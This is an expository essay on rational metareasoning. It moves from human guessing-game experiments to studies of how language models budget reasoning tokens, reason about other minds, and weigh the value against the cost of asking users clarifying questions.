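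The comparison has limits. A person can see at a glance that a wall in the corner is out of the way, but it is much harder to tell which of a stranger's opinions will matter. Unlike obstacles, people can also change what they do when they notice someone planning around them.

### Could the theory be wrong?

If we use people's choices to infer how much effort thinking takes, we can explain almost any choice. When a student chooses 18, we can say the third step wasn't worth the effort, but if she had chosen 17, we would have said it was. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier call this kind of argument "essentially circular".

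Beliefs about the opponent make the theory even more flexible. For example, the humanities group chose lower numbers than the science group in every version of the Barcelona experiment. Lower numbers normally indicate deeper reasoning, but Alaoui and Penta conclude that the students regarded the science group as the better reasoners. The humanities students could have found each step easier, expected more of their opponents, or chosen at random more often. Random choices average 15.5, which is low enough to be mistaken for careful reasoning.

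Alaoui and Penta reply that their main predictions don't depend on how large the cost is or how it changes from step to step. They assume only that the cost of each step stays the same when the bonus is the only part of the game that changes. Under that assumption, a larger bonus can never make a player reason less deeply, so the model would have been wrong if students had generally chosen higher numbers for the larger bonus.

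This answers the objection that no result could contradict the theory, but the test is fairly weak. The model is consistent with no change, and other theories also predict lower numbers. Suppose a student thinks her opponent will choose 20 with probability 0.1, 19 with probability 0.3, 18 with probability 0.35 and 17 with probability 0.25. Her expected payoffs, including the reward for a tie, are as follows.

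| Her choice | Bonus 20 | Bonus 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 24 | 30 |
| 18 | 27.5 | 45.5 |
| 17 | 26.5 | 47.5 |
| 16 | 21 | 36 |

She should choose 18 for the small bonus and 17 for the large one, without thinking any further about her opponent, because a larger bonus makes it worth giving up a token for a slightly better chance of winning it. This might also explain why the students in Cologne chose lower amounts in less time.

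A theory with hidden costs faces a harder test if researchers estimate its unknown quantities from one game and then use them to predict behavior in another. Alaoui and Penta tried this with results that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published in 2001. In one game, the first player wants the two players' choices to match and the second wants them to differ. Matching on one choice pays the first player 320, and matching on the other pays 80. Alaoui and Penta assumed two types of player and found that they could reproduce the second players' choices if 32 percent of players were the type that reasons less deeply.

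They then used the same percentage for a version in which the payoff of 320 was only 44. They predicted that all the first players would avoid the option that could pay 44, and that 84 percent of the second players would choose the best reply to this. The actual figures were 98 and 80 percent. The match is good, but they already had the results for both games. To fit the first game, they also had to make the oddly specific assumption that the deeper type reasoned further by four steps or some multiple of four.

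The best test changes how hard it is to reason further and leaves the payoffs alone. In *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2017) gave 80 of the Barcelona students a short tutorial explaining the whole chain of reasoning down to 11. The students then played for the small bonus against people who had not seen the tutorial. A student who had stopped at 18 because she could think no further might now choose a lower number, but one who had stopped there because she expected her opponent to choose 19 had no new reason to change.

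| Students who had the tutorial | Opponent | Change in average choice |
|---|---|---|
| Science group | Science group | −0.71 |
| Humanities group | Humanities group | −0.85 |
| Humanities group | Science group | −1.92 |
| Science group | Humanities group | No significant change |

The largest change came when students faced opponents they thought were better reasoners. The model predicts that the students' own understanding would have limited them most in this case. There was no clear change when science students faced the humanities group, and the model predicts that these students had already understood as much as they needed to.

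Besides saving the students effort, the tutorial told them that perfectly rational players would choose 11. Some may have copied 11 without asking whether it made sense against an opponent who had not been told this. The humanities students chose 11 nearly twice as often as the science students, so copying could account for part of their larger change. But copying would not explain why the science students chose lower numbers against one another and not against the humanities students. The model does explain this, and it needs no adjustment to the effort of thinking because the tutorial had removed most of that effort.

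## How language models spend computation, including on other minds

Researchers have to infer people's mental effort from choices and response times, but they can measure a language model's effort more directly. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and every token takes computation. By counting the tokens, an experimenter can see how much reasoning went into each question and whether the most reasoning went to the questions where it was most useful.

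### A reward for thinking that helps

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, built the value of computation into the reward they used to train language models. Their reward for a chain of thought is

R = log P(y | z, x) − log P(y | x) − γℓ(z)

Here x is the question, y is the correct answer, z is the chain of thought, ℓ(z) is its length in tokens, and γ is the penalty per token. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the model's chance of giving the correct answer.

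Suppose a chain of thought raises the model's chance of answering correctly from 20 to 80 percent. The gain in log probability is ln 4, or about 1.39, so with a penalty of 0.01 per token, the reward is positive only if the chain is shorter than 139 tokens. If the model already had a 90 percent chance, even reasoning that made the correct answer certain could be no longer than ten tokens.

De Sabbata and colleagues trained two of Meta's small Llama models on 4,096 questions about science, common sense, mathematics and logic. For each question, the model wrote four chains of thought and was then trained further on those that scored above the four's average. The larger model used 146 tokens per question, compared with 215 under a standard method that trains on any reasoning that leads to a correct answer, and its accuracy was slightly higher. The models also learned to adjust the length of their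 reasoning to the question. The smaller model's chains were about half as long on questions it could answer without reasoning.

The formula has no term for the value of an answer, so a model trained with it can learn which questions are hard but not how much their answers matter. An answer that determines whether a patient gets a ventilator receives the same reward as an answer to a trivia question.

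### One budget for a whole exam

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning models take account of how much each answer is worth. They gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, which listed the points for each question and set a single budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. The models could skip questions or answer them in any order. Omohundro's resource balance principle implies that a model should divide its tokens so that a few more would add the same expected score on any question.

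The table shows how closely the number of tokens used on a question correlated with three of the question's features. A correlation of 1 or −1 is perfect, and 0 means no relation.

| Questions in the exam | Position in the exam | Difficulty | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.38 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 20 | −0.48 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the exam questions in order until they ran out of tokens. In the longest exams, the five open-weight models did substantial work on only 40 percent of the questions. They used more tokens on harder questions, but apparently because they got stuck on them, since difficulty had little effect on which questions they tried first.

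Fan and colleagues also estimated which questions offered each model the most points per token. In one set of ten-question exams, 59 percent of the questions the models worked on were among the best by this measure, the same share that random selection would give. The models used about a third of their tokens on questions they had already failed when allowed 40,960 tokens for each question separately.

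Asking the models to plan their budget helped them reach more questions. In the longest exams, the open-weight models now worked on 54 percent of the questions. But the correlation between the tokens spent on a question and the points it was worth fell from 0.16 to 0.08, so the models spread their effort more evenly without directing it to the valuable questions.

The models would often have scored higher if they had split their budget equally among the questions. All seven scored lower on 20-question exams, by five points on average, than when they answered each question separately with a twentieth of the budget. Seeing all 20 questions at once may account for part of this gap. None of the seven models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so stronger models may divide their budget better.

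### Deciding before starting

Training can improve how models allocate computation. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained a very small model to predict, before starting a problem, how many tokens it would take. The model had to choose one of three levels of token use or skip the problem, and in the final stage of training it received a reward only if both its answer and its prediction were right. Each test had three problems in a fixed order. These are the average scores, out of 3, when the hard problems tended to come first.

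| Training | Budget of 1,024 tokens | Budget of 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Rewards for correct answers only | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| Cost prediction and skipping | 1.12 | 0.93 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on correct answers under a budget. Predicting how much computation a problem would take added no benefit with the larger budget, but it helped substantially with the smaller one, where a single bad start could use up the whole budget. Every problem counted for one point, so this experiment doesn't test whether a model can learn to spend more computation on problems that matter more, either.

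Much larger models also have trouble judging in advance how much thought a task needs. Many developers now let users choose a level of reasoning effort. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared these levels in eight models, including several from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. When models chose their own level from the task description, they did no better overall than when the level was chosen at random.

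Extra effort was often wasted. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money, since without it one model took an average of 21.5 steps instead of 5.4 and cost more than four times as much.

Sun and colleagues got better results by starting at the lowest level and retrying at the highest only if the first answer failed a check. For every model and test, this rule solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level, and it usually cost less. Some of the advantage must come from having two attempts. The rule also needs a reliable check, which is easy to find for a computer program but not for a prediction about people. For example, an agent may not find out whether a town will object to its plan until it has gone ahead.

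*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Meta, describes a system closer to the original theory. It uses one model to decide what to work on and others to do the work. The controlling model reviews what the run has established, lists possible next steps, judges which is worth doing with the remaining budget, and assigns it. All of this counts against the same budget as the work.

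With this arrangement, GPT-5.5 passed 71.5 percent of checks on a test of rebuilding computer programs, compared with 63.7 percent when it chose each step in a single call and 58.0 percent in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On small budgets, the extra deliberation could do more harm than good. This fits Horvitz and Breese's analysis, in which metareasoning helps only if its benefit exceeds the loss from having less time to solve the problem. But the arrangement also gave the controlling model a better memory and a tidier summary of its progress, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from judging what each step was worth.

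### When more thinking makes a choice worse

Thinking too long normally uses up an agent's time and money. It can also lead the agent to a worse choice, even if it has unlimited time and money.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, studied agents that can act at once or first use extra computation, for example to simulate where several possible actions would lead. On a test of answering questions from several documents, a small model succeeded 49 percent of the time without the extra computation and 97 percent of the time with it at every step. On Plancraft, a planning test based on the game Minecraft, the same model succeeded 29.8 percent of the time without it. Li and colleagues tried six existing rules for deciding when to compute more, and all of them lowered the success rate, one to 16.3 percent. Their own method did better than these rules, at 23.3 percent,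 but still worse than using no extra computation.

Most of these rules add computation when the model is uncertain, but how much that helps depends on the cause of the uncertainty. If several actions look promising, simulating them can reveal the best one. But if the model lacks an important fact, its simulations will lack it too, and may only elaborate its mistake. For example, an agent that can't decide between two ways of announcing a plan might learn something by imagining how residents would react to each. If it has no idea what the residents care about, the reactions it imagines will be based on guesses about them.

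On one fact-checking test, extra computation helped one model more when it was more uncertain, but helped another model less. Li and colleagues therefore fitted a simple rule for each agent based on its own experience. At random moments, they ran the task with and without the extra computation, recorded which went better, and fitted the rule to the results. On the fact-checking test, the rule raised the small model's success rate from 37.0 percent with no extra computation to 49.8 percent.

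Li and colleagues point out that metareasoning theory normally assumes computation can't have negative value before its cost is subtracted. They argue that this assumption fails when the same model both proposes and evaluates actions.

The assumption comes from Good's theorem, in which the agent can always keep its original choice after seeing a result. Li and colleagues' agents could also keep their original choices, but they gave their simulations too much weight. This violated Good's condition that the agent update by Bayes' rule, which would discount an unreliable result.

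In the choice between plans A and B, an agent without a human model chooses plan A and expects 76. Suppose it gets a human model that takes no computation but is right only half the time. An agent that knew this would ignore the model and still expect 76. An agent that believes the model is right 80 percent of the time will follow it and expect 83.8, but will average 73, which is 3 less than it would get without the model. Overconfidence in its model of the buyers hurt the seller in Vidal and Durfee's market in much the same way.

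Reasoning about minds may sometimes go wrong in a similar way. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models about nested beliefs in stories, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla will look for an apple. OpenAI's o3 answered 83.8 percent correctly at its lowest effort level and 69.3 percent at its highest. On two tests with simpler questions, the effort level made almost no difference.

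This is weaker evidence than the Plancraft result, because some of the wrong answers may be unfinished rather than badly reasoned. Gong and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens where they could. On the nested stories, the wrong answers of another model, DeepSeek-R1, were mostly between 8,000 and 10,000 characters long, which is about where such a limit would cut off English text. When Gong and colleagues stopped a smaller model after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1 to 70.6 percent, as we would expect if it had been reaching the limit before answering. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) presents some evidence that reasoning makes answers to such questions more reliable, but does not measure the effect.

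### Predicting others and acting on the prediction

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent chooses the best act after learning something. Language models have not always done this, even with a nearly perfect picture of the other player.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish two abilities. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do, which we can measure by counting wrong predictions. Functional theory of mind is the ability to respond well to them. Its measure is regret, the total amount by which the agent's payoffs fall short of the best possible:

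Σₜ (rₜ* − rₜ)

where rₜ is the agent's payoff in round t and rₜ* is what the best strategy against these particular players would have earned.

Models played 100 rounds of rock–paper–scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win scored 1 and a loss −1, so a player choosing at random would have an average regret of 1 per round.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
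|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama-2 could predict that its opponent would play rock again, but it still chose its own moves almost at random. These models date from 2023, and current ones would presumably do much better at such a simple game. But the difference between making a prediction and acting on it affects how we should interpret any test of whether a model understands people. Pretraining already gives a model a great deal of knowledge about people, but even accurate predictions are worth nothing to an agent unless they influence what it does.

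### Keeping track of what others know

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models on a game that requires reasoning about other minds. People walk in and out of a room while others move objects between a bag, a box and a basket. One player then has to name the contents of a container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Beforehand, the model can tell someone what is in a container, ask someone, or do nothing. Telling or asking deducts half a point.

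Sending a message deducts half a point, which makes this a small value-of-information problem. If the model's teammate left before someone swapped the apple for a ball, telling him about the swap earns one point, a net gain of half a point. If he saw the swap, telling him loses half a point. The model therefore has to work out whether its message would change his answer.

Without written reasoning, models released before mid-2025 did no better than chance, while the best recent ones matched people at judging what a teammate knew. This human comparison is rough because the people were ten volunteers from online groups interested in AI safety. No model was clearly better than chance at recognizing that its own information might be out of date because it had left the room. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect at everything, and reasoning helped most when the right move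 was to keep quiet.

Ackerman then made the game harder in two ways, by adding events that had no bearing on what anyone knew and by adding changes in what people knew or believed. For example, an object might move while the teammate was out and later move back, so that his belief became false and then true again. The irrelevant events had little consistent effect on models that answered without reasoning, but the added changes in knowledge or belief made those models less accurate. They couldn't reason for longer about harder cases, so the added difficulty led to mistakes rather than slower answers.

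When asked directly, the models correctly reported a teammate's false belief 99.7 percent of the time. When they had to inform him only if his belief was false, they acted correctly in 64.3 percent of cases. Giving them a list of what each player knew raised this to 97.4 percent. The models could evidently follow the rules and choose well when given the relevant beliefs, but they often failed to work those beliefs out while deciding what to do.

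### Matching a partner's depth

De Weerd and colleagues simulated competitive games in which agents usually gained an advantage by reasoning one step further than their opponents. When two agents want to cooperate, however, an extra step can make cooperation fail.

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had two agents based on Llama 3.3 play 15 rounds of a game without communicating. In each round, each agent chooses A or B, and both get 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. Suppose both have just chosen A.

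- A zero-order agent expects its partner to choose A again, so it switches to B.
- A first-order agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A.
- A second-order agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches to B.

A zero-order and a first-order agent therefore coordinate at once. Two first-order agents both stay, and two zero-order agents both switch, so neither pair scores. The second-order agent acts the same way as the zero-order agent, so it gains nothing from its two extra steps.

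When the agents could remember only the previous round, every pair whose depths differed by one scored the maximum of 75, and every other pair scored 0. The pattern was similar in more complicated tasks. For example, when two agents had to pass each other on a small grid, pairs whose depths differed by one took about 6 moves, while other pairs averaged between 23 and the limit of 30.

Mu and colleagues address this problem with an agent that estimates its partner's depth. It predicts what a zero-order, a first-order and a second-order partner would do, and relies on whichever prediction has been right most often. It scored at least 70 with every partner of fixed depth. Two such agents scored 0 together, because each kept adjusting to the other in the same way. A version that chose among the predictions partly at random avoided this and scored 68.

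These scores leave out the computation needed to imagine three partners before every move. Matching depths also mattered less when the agents had three options, because they had more ways to choose differently. Pairs with mismatched depths then scored between 41 and 66, and some did better than pairs one step apart. An agent working with people should therefore use computation to estimate how far they think ahead mainly when there are few ways to coordinate and a failure would have serious consequences.

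### Whether effort follows the stakes

If a model allocates computation according to its value, it should think harder about what people want when that matters more to the outcome. Researchers have tested only parts of this prediction. Fan and colleagues found that the points assigned to questions had almost no effect on how models divided their reasoning among them, but the questions were about mathematics.

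Others have tried to motivate models with rewards. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, inferred the preferences of seven models from their choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. They then asked the models for essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. Judges who didn't know about the outcomes compared the results. The prospect of a preferred outcome didn't improve the work, which won 51.2 percent of the time, close to chance. The models could evidently do better, because their work won 76.8 percent of the time when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to do well.

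Promises of money seem to have little effect either. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a small model wrote an average of 452 tokens with no incentive, 440 when the prompt offered money and 470 when it threatened a loss. *Artificial Effort* (2026) found no significant effect of payment on performance, and argues that language models have no effort to adjust because every query sets off a fixed process. That explanation can't be right for a reasoning model, which can write a hundred tokens about one question and ten thousand about another.

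None of these experiments varied how much people's values mattered to a decision and then measured how much a model reasoned about those values. An experimenter could do this fairly simply with the two plans, by giving a model the same facts about a town and changing only what plan A yields if residents object. If it yields 20, predicting their reaction is worth up to 15. If it yields 75, plan A is better than plan B however they feel, and a model that rationed its reasoning by how much it was worth would stop reasoning about the residents. A model can also use what it knows about people without writing anything down, so the experimenter would have to check whether its choices became more accurate as well as whether its reasoning became longer.

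## Assistants that weigh the cost of asking users what they want

An assistant booking a train for a man can infer which departure he would probably like, or it can ask him. Inferring takes computation, while asking takes the man's time. Some things that affect the choice, such as whether he needs a lie-in after a bad week, are hard to infer from the information the assistant has. But people use assistants to save effort, and an assistant that asked about everything would save them very little.

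### Early programs that asked

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) lists twelve principles for programs that share work with their users. The fifth is that a program unsure of what its user wants should be able to ask, but should consider that asking might bother the user needlessly. Horvitz applied the principles in LookOut, a program that read the emails a person opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the person would want to schedule something. Depending on that probability and on how much good or harm each response could do, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the person wanted help, or drafted the appointment without asking.

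LookOut had to estimate only whether the user wanted one particular service. *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a program that tries to learn a person's utility function. Chajewska and colleagues point out that learning the whole function is often infeasible because there are too many outcomes. Their program starts with a probability for each utility function the person might have and asks the question with the greatest expected value of information. It stops when the expected loss from acting on its current information falls below a set threshold.

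Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gave each question its own penalty for the time and mental effort of answering it. A typical question is whether the person would prefer a certain outcome for sure or a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. People find such questions hard, so Boutilier's program allows for mistaken answers.

### The net value of a question

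Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same idea to assistants built on language models. They score a possible question q as

NetVoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b) − c

Here b is the assistant's current beliefs about what the user wants, and V(b) is the expected utility of the best action given those beliefs. Each y is a possible answer, b_y is what the assistant would believe after hearing it, and c is the utility lost by asking. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, updates its beliefs and repeats. When no question has a positive net value, it acts.

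Suppose the assistant can book the man an early train or a late one, and estimates a 70 percent chance that he wants to arrive early. The table shows what each booking is worth to him in dollars.

| | He wants to arrive early (70%) | He would rather sleep (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the early train | 20 | 5 | 15.5 |
| Book the late train | 10 | 15 | 11.5 |
| Ask, then book | 20 | 15 | 18.5 |

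If the assistant doesn't ask, it should book the early train. Asking the user raises the expected value by $3, so if answering takes a dollar's worth of his time, asking is worth $2 on net.

The assistant also has to choose a seat for him, and it has no idea whether he prefers the window or the aisle. The right seat is worth an extra dollar to him. A guess will be right half the time, so asking would gain 50 cents on average, less than the question costs. The assistant should therefore ask about the time and guess the seat, even though it is more uncertain about the seat. If the man were busy enough that each answer cost him $4, the assistant should book the early train without asking anything.

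Dong and colleagues get the probabilities for the formula by prompting a language model. The model also simulates how a user with each possible preference would answer a question, and estimates the probabilities again after each answer. The method uses only yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, which limits the number of answers to simulate. Evaluating each candidate question still takes a lot of computation, and the term c covers only the user's time.

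### Animals, illnesses, flights and shopping

Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one task, the model had to identify an animal from a list of 100, for a reward of 1, or a patient's illness from a list of 15, for a reward of 10. In another, it had to predict which of three new flights a user would prefer, based on five of the user's past flight choices. The last task was online shopping, with details removed from the user's request.

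They compared the rule with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to ask, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The table shows Gemini's results on the guessing games. The score combines ten animals and one illness, so the maximum is 20 before subtracting the penalty for questions. The middle column gives the best alternative at each penalty level, chosen after seeing the results.

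| Price per question | Best alternative | Net-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

The rule did best at the three lowest costs of asking, without any tuning. At the highest cost, it did worse than never asking. Having the option to ask would not, on average, hurt an agent that estimated the value of its questions correctly, so the model must have overestimated the value of some answers.

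GPT-4.1 scored higher, but when the penalty for each question rose from 0.01 to 0.05, its average number of questions per animal fell only from 11.8 to 11.5. At the lower penalty, it scored slightly better when it always asked 20 questions about each animal and 10 about each illness (14.40) than when it followed the rule (14.14).

The flight task is closer to learning what someone wants. GPT-4.1 scored 0.17 without asking anything and 0.36 when it followed the rule, asking 1.5 questions on average. It also scored 0.36 when it always asked four questions. In the shopping task, questions helped much less, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better by never asking when the penalty for asking was 0.05.

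Two games show how the net-value rule accounts for stakes. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions, with only 55 percent confidence that the animal was an alpaca, because the expected benefit of another answer didn't justify asking. The method that waited for 90 percent confidence reached the same answer after 17 questions. In the diagnosis game, where the stakes were higher, that method stopped after nine questions with 90 percent confidence in the wrong illness. The net-value rule continued to 13 questions and reached the correct diagnosis.

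### Estimating what is worth knowing

In these games, Dong and colleagues told the assistant that an illness was worth ten times as much as an animal. An assistant handling an ordinary request has to estimate the stakes itself. If it thought the difference between the two trains mattered to the man only a quarter as much as it really did, it would value the question about them at 75 cents instead of $3 and wouldn't ask.

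Language models also disagree about which facts are worth pursuing. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, gave 11 models 142 short arguments and asked whether each was worth pursuing for each of 71 topics. Most pairs of models gave judgments that correlated at between 0.2 and 0.6. These judgments did not concern any particular decision, so they may not carry over to booking a train, but they suggest that an assistant's questions depend a good deal on which model its developer chose.

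The models also failed to discount repeated information reliably. De Lima and Yang had one Qwen model rate information very similar to something a person had already confirmed. It gave a score of 0.90 when it couldn't see the earlier exchange and 0.89 when it could. When the prompt said that repetition was less valuable, seeing the exchange lowered the score much more, from 0.82 to 0.26. The smaller models often failed to follow even this instruction.

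### One answer for many preferences

An assistant needs fewer questions if people's preferences tend to go together. Somebody who wants a cheap hotel probably also wants a cheap restaurant. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study this with a simple mathematical model. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups. Members of one group start with a yes on everything and members of the other with a no, and then each preference flips with probability p. The assistant asks about k preferences and guesses the rest. If it gets B of them wrong, the user's utility is

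n − k − B

so answering a question costs the user as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose there are ten preferences, the groups are equally large and p is 0.1. The table shows the expected results, with an extra column for questions that cost only 0.3.

| Questions asked | Other preferences guessed correctly | Utility at a price of 1 | Utility at a price of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
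| 1 | 82% | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 82% | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 88% | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| 10 | None left to guess | 0 | 7.0 |

At a price of 1 per question, the assistant should ask one question if the ten preferences are related and none if they are unrelated, because each answer would then settle only one preference, which it could have guessed correctly half the time. At a price of 0.3, it should ask about all ten unrelated preferences but only three related ones. Correlation therefore makes the first question more valuable and most of the later ones unnecessary.

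People with unusual tastes do badly under this policy. If 90 percent of users belong to one group and the price of asking is 1, the assistant gets the best average result by asking nothing and assuming everyone belongs to that group. It then guesses nine in ten preferences correctly for the majority and one in ten for everyone else. Park and colleagues show that a designer who gives extra weight to the worst-served users should often have the assistant ask more.

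They also used real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people. They counted each person's top two as liked and set a penalty of 0.3 for each question. Asking four questions gave the best average result, but asking about all ten kinds was best with a strong enough aversion to inequality.

### Questions that help only in sequence

In the sushi data, the average result didn't improve until the third question. An assistant that looked only one question ahead would therefore ask nothing and miss the benefit of asking four. The table above shows the same problem on a smaller scale. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, asking three questions is better than asking one, but asking two is worse than asking one, because the second answer either agrees with the first or cancels it out, and neither improves the remaining guesses.

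Boutilier had identified this problem in Chajewska and colleagues' method. Dong and colleagues' rule has the same weakness, as does any meta-greedy policy.

Suppose the train is worth $20 to the man. A coach would be worth $30 if he minds neither a long journey nor a cramped seat, and $10 otherwise. Each has an independent 50% chance of bothering him, so the coach has an expected value of $15. If he says the long journey is fine, that rises to $20, which only matches the train, so the question has no value by itself. But the assistant could then ask about the seat. Suppose each answer costs him 50 cents, and the assistant asks about the seat only if he doesn't mind the long journey. The expected value is then $21.75 after subtracting the cost of the questions, compared with $20 for booking the train without asking.

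### Training an assistant on whole conversations

Training can avoid this problem by rewarding an assistant for how the conversation turns out. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) did this for image-generation requests in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They took very detailed descriptions of photographs, removed 1 to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, the small language model Qwen3-8B, could question a simulated user that knew the full description but answered only what it was asked. The assistant then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of the removed details that the description included.

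Training raised this share from 27.7 to 78.2 percent when the assistant could ask one question for each hidden detail. It made almost no difference when the assistant couldn't ask anything, so the assistant had learned to ask better questions, not just to guess better.

Pranav M R and colleagues trained one version of the assistant with simulated users who might stop answering at any point, rather than penalizing it for each question. They hoped it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. This version did no better with impatient users than one trained only with patient users, recovering 65.9 percent of the hidden details compared with 69.1 percent. When the assistants could decide when to stop asking, both tended to stop too early and recovered fewer details.

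Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the version trained with patient users on 76 people over 456 rounds. Each person saw a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15.

| Average per round | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
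| Tokens the assistant used | 5,563 | 2,698 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant produced better images in less time and with half the computation. People answered fewer questions but read and wrote more words, so it is less clear whether the assistant saved them effort.

This experiment addresses a question that Dong and colleagues leave open, which is who decides how heavily to penalize an assistant for asking. They apply the same penalty to every question and acknowledge that measuring the real burden on users is an unsolved problem. An assistant will pester people if its designer sets the penalty too low and guess if the penalty is too high. Letting people stop the questions when they have had enough avoids having to set a penalty. But people can't know how useful the next question would have been, and may stop just before an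 important one.

The reward also treats every hidden detail as equally important. Like De Sabbata and colleagues' reward for useful reasoning, it can teach a model which questions get answers but not how much the answers matter.

### How asking affects the user's judgment

Besides taking time and effort to answer, an assistant's questions can change how carefully people check what it does next. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people who used an assistant to plan everyday purchases, trips and meals.

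Each scenario had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and a preference left open. For example, one person needed a smart lock installed within a week, and might want to install it herself or have someone else do it. Half the participants received a plan immediately. The others first answered questions about two of the three open preferences, and the plan followed their answers. Everybody saw three plans, two of which broke a requirement. For instance, a plan might suit someone who wanted to install the lock herself, but have the lock arrive after two weeks.

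| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Participants who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they accepted more plans that contained mistakes. When the mistake was in a part of the plan they had answered a question about, they accepted 60 percent of plans and pointed out the mistake 23 percent of the time. When it was in the other part, they accepted 43 percent and pointed it out 37 percent of the time. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people regarded a topic as settled once the assistant had asked about it and followed their answer.

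The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of receiving a plan that fits, because the questions led to both. The participants also didn't have to live with the lock or pay for the trip, so they may have checked less carefully than they would at home. But people might well miss even more of the errors that require looking something up. In a pilot study, 6 of 21 people noticed that the plan broke a requirement, which they could do by comparing it with a short list, but only one found a statement that contradicted the plan's sources.

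The net-value rule could include this effect. Suppose one in ten of the assistant's bookings contains a mistake that would cost the man $50, and asking him about the train makes him 13 percentage points more likely to accept a booking with a mistake. This lowers the value of the question by 65 cents, from $2 to $1.35. The assistant should still ask, but it should also check its own work more carefully on the subjects it has asked about, as Zheng and colleagues recommend.

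### Task preferences and human values

These assistants learned what somebody wanted from a particular task. In each test, the researchers had fixed the task and could tell a good result from a bad one. The net-value rule requires both, because it values an answer by how much it improves a specified decision. De Lima and Yang point out that a recruiter may learn something useful without planning to, such as that a candidate once worked at NASA. Under the rule, such a discovery has no value unless it affects a decision the assistant has already considered.

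An assistant booking a train for a man needs to know whether he wants to arrive early, but not why. He might be visiting his sick mother or hoping to avoid the crowds. If the same assistant later helped him decide whether to move to another city, it would need to know which of these was true, but it might have booked thousands of trains successfully without ever having a reason to ask.

More questions are worth asking when an assistant can remember the answers. The question about seats would gain only 50 cents on one trip but $5 over ten, so an assistant that expects to book all ten should ask it once and remember the answer. But the man's preferences may change. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) proves that asking again is worthwhile when the penalty for asking plus the chance of a misleading answer is less than the chance of error without asking.

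Asking people about a task is also much easier than asking about their values. The participants trying to reproduce a photograph could look at it whenever they liked. A woman deciding how much of her life to give up to care for her father has nothing similar to consult, and may not know what she wants until she has thought about it for months. In an assistance game, the machine assumes the person knows her preferences from the start.

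All these methods also serve only the person answering the questions. An assistant that schedules deliveries for a supermarket manager would ask what he wants, but would ask about the neighbors' sleep only if their sleep affected something he cares about.
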